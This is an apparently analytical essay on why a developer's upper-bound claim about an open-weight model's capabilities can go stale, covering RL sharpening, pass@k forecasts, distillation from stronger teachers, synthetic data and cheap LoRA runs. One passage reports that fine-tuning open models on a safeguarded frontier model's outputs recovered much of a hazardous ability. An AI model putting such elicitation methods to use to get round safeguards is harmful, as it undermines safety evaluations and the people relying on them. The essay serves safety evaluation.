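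DeepSeek was following a result that OpenAI had already shown. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length, in September 2024 and released the full version in December, but kept the details of the training secret. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 as the first open-weight model to match or surpass o1. About four months passed between the o1 preview and the publication of a similar method. OpenAI's lead was longer than that, because it had developed its method before the preview.

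GRPO had been public since February 2024, eleven months before R1. Outsiders had the formula, but they probably lacked good evidence that it was worth running at such a scale on a strong base model. The o1 preview supplied some of that evidence without revealing the method. If OpenAI's lead over public methods was also only four months when it tested gpt-oss in August 2025, the upper bound from that test covered public methods only until the end of that year.

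### Does this training create ability or make it reliable?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Some think the base model could already solve the problems, but only rarely, and that training makes it solve them reliably. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares this to a Formula 1 team that spends the season getting more speed out of the same chassis. In mathematics, reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems has beaten supervised training on millions of examples, which is easier to explain if the base model already had most of the ability.

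Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view. They measured pass@k before and after training. This is what happened to a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training set:

| GRPO training steps | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 256 (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
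| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score, but over many attempts the model solved fewer different problems than before. The pattern held across several model families and in programming and visual reasoning. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, while another trained version of it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to most of these problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

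Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024, when GRPO improved their model's majority-vote accuracy but not its pass@k. Newer results are often similar. *What Broke & Why* reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tests factual recall, trained models did much better than base models with few attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. In that case, training seems to have made facts already in the model easier to retrieve instead of adding new ones.

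The opposing camp points to work on longer training, such as the ProRL project, in which models found kinds of solutions that the base model had not produced. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* and think both camps are partly right. In their mathematical analysis, the expected update to an option is proportional to the probability the model already gives it. Early training therefore strengthens good options that are already common and barely affects a better but rare one. Once the common options are close to certain, their growth slows, and an occasional success with the rare option can start to shift probability toward it.

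That fits the difference in scale between the experiments, since the table above stops at 450 steps and R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

A model can also learn to solve new problems while its average score falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed to solve in testing, and a noticeable fraction of them became solvable during training. Overall pass@256 can still fall if the model becomes unable to solve other problems. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

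Some evidence for new ability is weaker than it looks because the models were given few attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pre-trained model raises both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions it mainly sharpens existing ability. But in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base model sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained one, so a gain at pass@32 doesn't establish a new ability. *KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search for information over many steps, reports that two attempts by the trained model beat sixteen by the original. Sharpening could produce that result too, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds within sixteen attempts only 15% of the time.

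Long tasks make it even harder to distinguish better reliability from a new ability. If a task has twenty steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete it about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 97%, the model will complete the task more than half the time. This improvement in reliability can look like a new ability to someone who sees only whether the whole task was completed.

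In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect depends on the model's starting point. If a model already produces complete solutions sometimes, training can make them more frequent. If it has the component skills but never combines them, or lacks some of them, reinforcement learning alone may have nothing to reward.

### Using many attempts to forecast later training

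The dispute matters to safety evaluators because, if training only sharpens what a model can already do, they can estimate some future gains without knowing the future methods. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test, and its attempts are independent. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it would solve about 63% of them (1 − 0.99^100), even though its single-attempt score of 1% looks like inability. A later training method might enable it to solve many of those problems on the first attempt. Similarly, the 75% that OpenAI projected for gpt-oss after 367 attempts may give some indication of what better training could achieve in one.

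To estimate pass@k, an evaluator draws n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that are correct. The chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages over all problems. It makes sense to do this for the base model as well as the fine-tuned one, since the table shows that training can lower pass@256. An evaluator who sampled only the trained model would have forecast 63.9% instead of 69.1%.

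The forecast held easily as an upper bound in that experiment. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the best single-attempt score, 28.3%, was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A better algorithm could therefore gain 40 points without creating any new ability.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) uses pass@k at large k for a related purpose, to predict which of several fine-tuned models will perform best after reinforcement learning. That requires only a ranking, whereas an upper-bound claim needs a specific number, which depends heavily on k. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the forecast is 63% at k = 100, 92% at k = 256 and practically 100% at k = 1,000. No value of k is obviously right, so evaluators should fix it before they see the results.

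When k is large, a model can also get answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck.

### Where the forecast breaks

Duan tested how well gains on individual problems can be predicted. Duan compared eighteen trained versions of two small base models, most of them from other research groups, on competition problems that the base model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts. Independent training runs largely produced gains on the same problems, so the gains were not just noise. But the base model's success rate on a problem predicted the gain poorly, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29 for the two models.

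Gains from an existing trained version predicted those of a new run better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34, against 0.36 and 0.17 for the best measure taken from the base model. An evaluator who has already fine-tuned a model once therefore has useful evidence about which tasks later training will improve. Duan also found that a model's final accuracy is much easier to predict than its gain. This helps if the danger threshold is an average over many tasks, but less if the safety case rests on one skill, as gpt-oss's biology case largely rested on finding errors in laboratory protocols.

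Duan's main analysis left out problems that the base model never solved, which are the ones an inability argument depends on most. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in 256 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2% per attempt. A training run with millions of attempts on similar problems may well produce successes that the evaluator never saw.

Even a true success rate close to zero may not last. Qu trained three small language models on artificial tasks that required combining simple operations. Some versions could perform every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined tasks, they succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. A pass@k of zero would have correctly predicted the failure of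 reinforcement learning alone, but not the success of the two methods together. Evaluators can check for this possibility by testing the component skills separately. A model that has every component skill but fails at the combined task is worrying, because a few good examples might be enough to teach it to combine them.

Many dangerous tasks also lack an automatic checker, so evaluators cannot easily score hundreds of attempts. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tries a different measure for open-ended work, based on how well a base model tells better answers from worse ones. In a trial on health questions, the ranking of three models after reinforcement learning broadly matched the prediction. Three models are too few to support a safety claim, but the approach could be useful where pass@k isn't practical.

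Forecasts are probably more reliable for some subjects than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the performance of the best post-trained models with the computing power used to pre-train them. On some tasks, the best results soon settled at a level set by model size, while in mathematics they kept rising. An upper bound on a skill that behaves like mathematics will therefore go out of date sooner than a bound on one that settles.

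The forecast fails most clearly when the new training data comes from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than the base model, whether the models had few or many attempts at each problem. Sampling the base model when it came out in 2024 would not have revealed that gain, because R1 did not yet exist.

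## Better training data: synthetic data and learning from stronger models

An outsider can also improve an old model by training it on better data with a familiar objective. Much of that data now comes from other models. Synthetic data is text that a model wrote. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). People use these techniques either to teach a student a way of working, such as checking each step of a calculation, or to give it facts it never saw in pre-training. The two uses have different consequences for an upper-bound claim.

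### How people build a synthetic dataset

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, documented the process in unusual detail. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in mathematics, programming and science, usually making 31,600 training examples for each variant and fine-tuning the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them. The process has six steps:

1. Collect seed material. Theirs was questions from competitions, forums and textbooks, plus some that a model had written. The best source of programming questions gave an average score 17 points higher than the worst.
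2. Have a teacher model write out its reasoning and an answer to each question. They eventually took 16 answers per question.
3. Check the answers. A program can compare them with known solutions or run code against tests, and another model can judge the rest.
4. Remove duplicates, so that the student doesn't see the same question over and over.
5. Fine-tune the student on what remains.
6. Measure the result on held-out tasks. Guha and colleagues deleted training questions that closely resembled test questions, and left four of their tests untouched until they had settled the whole process.

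Wrong answers can get past the third step, but in mathematics they did surprisingly little harm. Student models trained on answers that a GPT model had approved averaged 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for those trained on a random selection of the same size. No filter clearly beat keeping everything. A solution with a mistake at the end may still teach a good method. This is less likely to be true of factual training, where a wrong sentence teaches a wrong fact.

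Synthetic data can also lack variety, because a model prompted for thousands of texts tends to repeat itself. For reasoning, though, quality mattered more than variety. Using the two best sources of programming questions gave an average score about 5 points higher than using sixteen.

If test questions leak into the training data, the student model may score well by remembering the answers. In a developer's own test, this makes the upper bound too high, which errs on the side of caution. Leakage in later work by outsiders makes the bound look more outdated than it is.

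### Older models learn to reason

When DeepSeek published R1, it also released six older Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples written with R1. It used only supervised fine-tuning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, lists the two smallest as versions of Qwen2.5-Math. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested both before and after distillation under the same conditions, on the AIME mathematics competition:

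| Starting model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3% | 28.7% | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 52.3% | 8.7% | 39.0% |

A single year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores are uncertain by several points, but the gains are far larger than that. The gains are about as large on the 2025 problems, which did not exist when DeepSeek released the models, so leaked questions can't explain them.

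The distilled Llama models scored 50.4% (8 billion weights) and 70.0% (70 billion) on AIME 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* compares them with GPT-4o (9.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%), but not with the same Llama models before distillation.

Distillation also beat reinforcement learning from the same starting weights. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the same starting model scored 72.6% after distillation. Reinforcement learning can also improve a distilled model. One group used it to raise the distilled 7-billion-weight model's score from 55.5% (by DeepSeek's measurement) to 69.8%.

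An evaluator who competently fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 2024 would have missed most of this gain, just like one who only sampled it.

Datasets kept improving after that. Guha and colleagues report four successive generations of 7-billion-weight models trained on open data, which scored 12.7%, 25.3%, 38.7% and 53.3% on AIME 2025. All four appeared between January 2025, when R1 was published, and June 2025. The last model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 7.3% in tests reported in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

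For the last generation, Guha and colleagues replaced the teacher, R1, with QwQ-32B, a smaller model that scored lower than R1 on several tests, including by 23 points on one science test. Its students still did better, averaging 71.6% in mathematics against 64.8% for R1's students. Students of a third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored only 0.5% in programming, against 29.5% for QwQ-32B's students. An evaluator who tries a single teacher, even the strongest one available, could badly underestimate what the student can do.

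### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and use. One early error can lead the student into a situation that never came up in the teacher's examples.

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having the student write the answers and the teacher grade them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to playing your own game while a coach grades every move.

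The teacher grades each token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. At each point in the answer, the student's penalty is

log π_student(next token) − log π_teacher(next token),

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and everything the student has written so far. If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 40% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the penalty is log(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the penalty is −0.4, a small reward. Averaged over the student's answers, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher, and training reduces it. A thousand-token answer thus yields a thousand grades, where reinforcement learning with a checked answer yields one.

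Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, who compared the two methods on a student that had already been through ordinary distillation:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | not reported |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| or on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a higher score with a tenth of the computing time. The comparison excludes the computing time used to create the teacher, but an outsider who downloads a teacher doesn't need to create it.

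The method can also fail. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with a larger teacher that had a slightly higher test score. The student fell back to roughly its level before the reinforcement learning. They concluded that the teacher must reason much as the student does and must also have learned something the student's training did not include. Some failing runs recovered when the student was first trained with ordinary distillation from the same teacher. The teacher's grades also became less reliable late in long answers, so the method may help less on tasks that take many steps.

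A failed attempt at distillation is therefore weak evidence of a limit in the student. The requirements for distillation are also loosening. The basic method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the owner of a closed model can withhold. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a judge model writes comments on the student's answer, and a teacher that has read the comments supplies the probabilities. The method doesn't need the judge's own probabilities, and the judge can even use a different tokenizer. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation earlier in training, where the student continues ordinary text and the teacher grades the continuations without an answer checker.

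### Adding facts the model never learned

Training on reasoning traces mostly teaches a model a method. Adding knowledge is harder, because a language model usually has to be trained on a fact many times, in different wordings, before it can use that fact, and a specialist document may state it only once.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) turned a small collection of texts into a large one and then continued pre-training a model on it. They started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote passages on how pairs and groups of three of these were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original.

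After training on the new passages, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts without being able to consult them, up from 39.5% before. Guessing would give 25%. Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse, and training on paraphrases helped much less than training on the new passages.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model in which knowledge is a network of links. If one passage connects A to B and another connects B to C, the synthetic text can state the connection between A and C outright. The share of links that the student knows after t rounds of writing is roughly

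p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t).

Here p is the share of links stated in the source, and C is the further share that someone could deduce from it. The sum runs over groups of links, where μ(k) is the share in group k and a_k is how quickly new passages cover that group. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and knowledge levels off at p + C. More synthetic text brings the student closer to that limit, but only new source material can raise it.

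Later work tried to teach models more from the same texts. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) had a model devise different ways to study each document and apply them. The student model learned less from synthetic questions and answers than from this method, although they covered more of the tested facts. The paper attributes this to their lack of variety.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Mixed Training* that results from four existing recipes levelled off as they added data, while results from an equal mix of questions and rewritten documents kept improving up to 700 million tokens. With that mix, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 67.0% on the same collection of texts. Yang and colleagues had reached 56.2%, but they started from a different version of Llama, so not all of the difference comes from better data.

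The benefit of using a stronger model to write the training data also depended on the recipe. When Han and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter writer with a 70-billion-parameter one, the student model improved by 4.5% on average when trained on generated documents, but by only 0.1% when trained on generated questions.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, again used Llama 3 8B, with the same 265 texts and 455 million tokens. They used seven fixed instructions, such as explaining a text like a teacher or drawing out its implications, and report matching or beating more elaborate methods. In a separate experiment on encyclopedia passages, accuracy was 58.2% with five synthetic versions of each passage and 70.7% with 27. An evaluator who stopped at five would have reported an upper bound that anyone could beat by generating more versions with the same program.

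Training a model on new knowledge can damage its other skills. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about those documents from 18% to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. The lab then mixed in general conversations and used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation. The final model scored 41% on the document questions and 83% on instruction following. If an evaluator's knowledge training has this side effect, the model may score low on a practical task because of the damage, and an outsider with a later method could repair it.

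Letting a model look facts up can work better than training it on them. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B search the texts without training on them, it scored 60.4%, more than the trained model scored from memory. With both training and search, the score was 62.6%. Han and colleagues later found a larger benefit from adding training to search, a relative improvement of 9.1% on average across several models and tests. Testing a model with good search tools therefore already captures much of the gain from this kind of training, at least where the relevant documents are available. Search is a much poorer substitute for better reasoning, so new reasoning data is probably the greater threat to an upper-bound claim.

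### A bound depends on the teacher

The student's weights are fixed at release, but the teachers available to outsiders improve every few months. An upper bound measured with the best teacher of 2025 therefore doesn't cover training with the best teacher of 2026.

A developer with a strong unreleased model has a temporary advantage, because it can use a teacher that nobody else has on the evaluation date. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, outsiders should be able to download a comparable teacher within about a year. They can then generate as much data as they can afford on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. Yang and colleagues relied on the closed GPT-4 in 2024, but Tang and colleagues later used gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, for the same texts.

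Safeguards don't fully prevent closed models from serving as teachers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues reported that fine-tuning open-weight models on a safeguarded frontier model's outputs recovered about 40% of the ability gap in a hazardous domain. Using a stronger frontier model or more data increased that share.

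Evaluators also have less time to gather data than outsiders, who have years and can build on each other's work. OpenAI had to test gpt-oss with the small and patchy datasets it could assemble before release. Thinking Machines Lab could use the existing OpenThoughts dataset without repeating the thousand experiments behind it. Training on 400,000 prompts and answers from that dataset brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, before any on-policy distillation.

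A developer can narrow the gap by trying several teachers, including its best internal model, and by adding data until the score stops rising. It should then list the teachers and the amount of data in the published claim, so that others can tell when something better becomes available.

### What a better teacher cannot supply

The student's size still matters, even when the teacher is the same. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while the Qwen students distilled from it scored 33.8% with 1.5 billion weights, 49.1% with 7 billion and 62.1% with 32 billion. Han and colleagues estimate that to match search, a 14-billion-weight model needs 102 times as much synthetic text as source material, and a 1.7-billion-weight model needs 813 times as much. A small model may therefore stay below a threshold that a larger one would cross with the same data. But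 these figures don't prove that the limit is permanent, since better training methods have repeatedly improved the performance of models of the same size.

Hands-on expertise is harder to pass on than written knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab compares it to sport, which people learn through repeated practice because so much of the skill is never put into words. A model that has only read about such a skill can generate more text about it without adding what the original text left out. This limitation supports an upper bound only until someone records the skill in a form that a model can learn from, such as detailed logs of experts at work.

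The lack of an automatic check also makes some skills harder to train. DeepSeek had no dependable way to score writing, so for that skill it used examples prepared by people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Distillation partly avoids this problem because the teacher's text or grades replace the checker. But Thinking Machines Lab warns that a student can learn its teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. When nobody can easily check the answers, an outsider may train a model that sounds expert but is often wrong, and an evaluator may have trouble telling it from a capable one.

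## Cheaper adaptation: fewer examples, fewer trained parameters, smaller budgets

Better objectives and teachers raise the score that an old model can reach, and more efficient training makes it possible to reach an existing score on a smaller budget.

In an invented example, a developer finds during an evaluation that a $1 million fine-tuning run takes its model past a capability threshold, while nothing it tries for $100,000 comes close. It therefore claims only that nobody with $100,000 or less can cross the threshold. If the price of the $1 million run halves every year, it falls below $100,000 after about 3.3 years (log₂ 10), and the claim becomes false even though nobody has beaten the developer's own score.

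If a run costs C and its price falls by a factor of f each year, it fits a budget of B after log(C/B)/log(f) years. If the price fell fourfold each year, the claim in the example would last only 1.7 years. A new method could also cut the price all at once.

Claims about richer attackers have the same problem. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss. If prices halve every year, $1 million will buy as much training in 3.3 years as $10 million buys today.

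### Training less than one per cent of the weights

A language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W' = W + BA.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. Their product, BA, is the same size as W, but the changes it can make are limited because each of its rows is a mixture of A's 16 rows. A higher rank allows more varied changes but uses more memory. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. After training, the trainer can add BA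 to W, and the new model runs as fast as the old one.

The main saving is in memory. For each weight, full fine-tuning also stores a gradient, which gives the direction of the next change, and running averages of past gradients. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) cites an estimate that fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model can take over 100 GB of GPU memory. LoRA needs the extra storage only for its small matrices.

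In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues reduced memory needs further with QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights from 16 bits each to 4. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB GPU, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 GB.

LoRA reduces the hardware needed for fine-tuning much more than it reduces the number of calculations. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. But Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the lab's results, estimates that LoRA still takes about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore helps people who lack the hardware for full fine-tuning more than it cuts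 costs for those who already have it.

### When the cheap version is as good

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA usually doesn't give much worse results than full fine-tuning, so an evaluator can't set it aside on those grounds. In supervised fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning if the trainer applied it to all the model's layers and used a learning rate about ten times higher. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for LoRA's small matrices to absorb, and in some cases when each update used many examples.

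In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The lab attributes this to how little information the training supplies. Each checked answer gives the model about one bit, little more than whether the answer was right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million trainable parameters. By the same reasoning, the lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which trained on 5.3 million attempts.

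Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, to adjust Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83%. The starting score looks low, since the paper also quotes 88.2% for the untrained model under a different test setup, so part of the gain probably comes from the format of the answers. A wider set of six mathematics tests is more informative:

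| Numbers trained | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2% |

Training only thirteen parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights. It did not reduce the run's compute in proportion, because the model still had to generate every attempt.

Other comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a careful comparison in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. The evidence on teaching models new knowledge is mixed. In a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full training in continued pre-training of a Llama model, and rank 256 did not close the gap. But *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that higher-rank LoRA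 matched or slightly beat full training at teaching newer facts to a small Gemma model.

LoRA falls furthest short of full fine-tuning on work with many steps. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to take customers through procedures such as booking a trip or making an insurance claim, then had another model score the conversations from 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for task success and LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54. On insurance, the most complex procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA at most 2.10. The LoRA models nearly always finished the travel conversation, but they skipped steps or ended in the wrong place.

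If this result holds up, it would reassure an evaluator worried about cheap training for long, complicated tasks. It may not hold up, because Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA. They argue that another wouldn't have helped, since the LoRA model had already begun to overfit. But scores on travel booking fell as the rank rose, which could also be a sign of poor settings. They also found that the changes made by full fine-tuning don't fit into a rank-128 matrix, but a different, simpler change might work just as well.

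LoRA's results depend heavily on its rank, and studies disagree about which ranks work. Thinking Machines Lab got reinforcement learning to work at rank 1, but Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, found rank 8 too low and got their best results at rank 256. Kazakov (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that plain LoRA was stable at low ranks and failed abruptly at higher ones. Two newer variants stayed stable over a wider range and competed with full fine-tuning while training less than 0.6% of the weights. An evaluator who gets a poor result from LoRA at one rank has therefore learned little about what an outsider could do with it.

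### From 800,000 examples to one

Training data can also be expensive, especially when experts have to write it. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. That same month, in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to get a similar effect from 1,000.

They collected 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each, and then selected 1,000 that were varied, well formatted and too hard for two existing models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. They also used a trick called budget forcing when running the model. Whenever it tried to stop reasoning too early, their program removed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. This is how the result compares with other models of about the same size on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition:

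| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | none | 26.7% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so budget forcing added two correct answers. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) questions how much the "Wait" trick contributes and attributes most of s1's apparent improvement with longer reasoning to the researchers cutting answers off early. That criticism doesn't affect the larger gain, from 26.7% to 50.0%, which came from the thousand examples.

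The result depended on which thousand examples were chosen. Models trained on examples selected by simpler methods, such as picking at random, scored about 30 points lower on average, while training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen thousand. Much of the work behind s1 therefore went into preparing and selecting the data. Muennighoff and colleagues then published the selected examples, so anyone who repeats the training can skip that work.

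In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used group-relative policy optimization to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results (73.6% and 35.9%).

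Many other problems worked nearly as well when used alone for training. One was to find the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could already do every step up to the last, a cube root, and it often got that right too. During training, it soon solved the sail problem almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand further training steps.

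Training on a single example can still take a lot of computation. At 1,024 attempts per step, the best model trained on the sail problem had made about 1.9 million attempts at it. But one-example training removes the need for a dataset, which could matter more than computing costs in a field where good problems with checkable answers are scarce. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

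### What a run costs

In 2026, Khan and colleagues used reinforcement learning with LoRA to raise DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's score on the 2024 AIME from 28.9% to 40.0%. They limited training to 24 hours on one A40, an older GPU with 48 GB of memory, at a rental cost of about $7.20. Their study covered five models at three LoRA ranks each, and those 15 runs would cost about $108 at the same price, so an outsider can afford many failed runs.

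Other published costs are similarly low. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives a cost of about $9 for Tina, a project that improved the reasoning of another 1.5-billion-weight model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of fine-tuning s1, a much larger model, at a few tens of dollars.

These prices cover only the last stage of training. Someone else had already paid for DeepScaleR's extensive reinforcement learning, and the s1 figure excludes the cost of the data. Most of the models are also much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. The runs differ in model, method and test, so they don't give an annual rate like the one in the example above. But they do show that a budget limit of $100,000, or even $1,000, allows a great deal of fine-tuning.

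Expertise in fine-tuning is also becoming easier to acquire. The *lora primer* in the documentation for Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, warns customers about a common mistake with LoRA, which is to keep the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) examines whether nine newer variants of LoRA owe their reported advantage to badly tuned comparisons, and suggests that the plain version may be enough. A beginner who reads such guides can avoid failed runs that experts had a few years earlier.

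### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Thirteen numbers or one example cannot hold much new knowledge, so the ability must have been mostly in the model already. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues measured how few randomly chosen parameters they could train and still bring out such an ability. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

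A follow-up by Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offers a way to tell this from teaching. The model sees the training examples one at a time. Before learning from each, it predicts the answer, and its error is counted in bits. The excess description length is the sum, over all n examples, of

(error on the example before learning from it) − (average test error after all training).

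This is roughly how much useful information the model took from the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models both start with an error of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5. The first drops to 0.5 after ten examples, so its total is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, so its total is about 10,000 × 0.75 = 7,500 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already and the second had to learn it.

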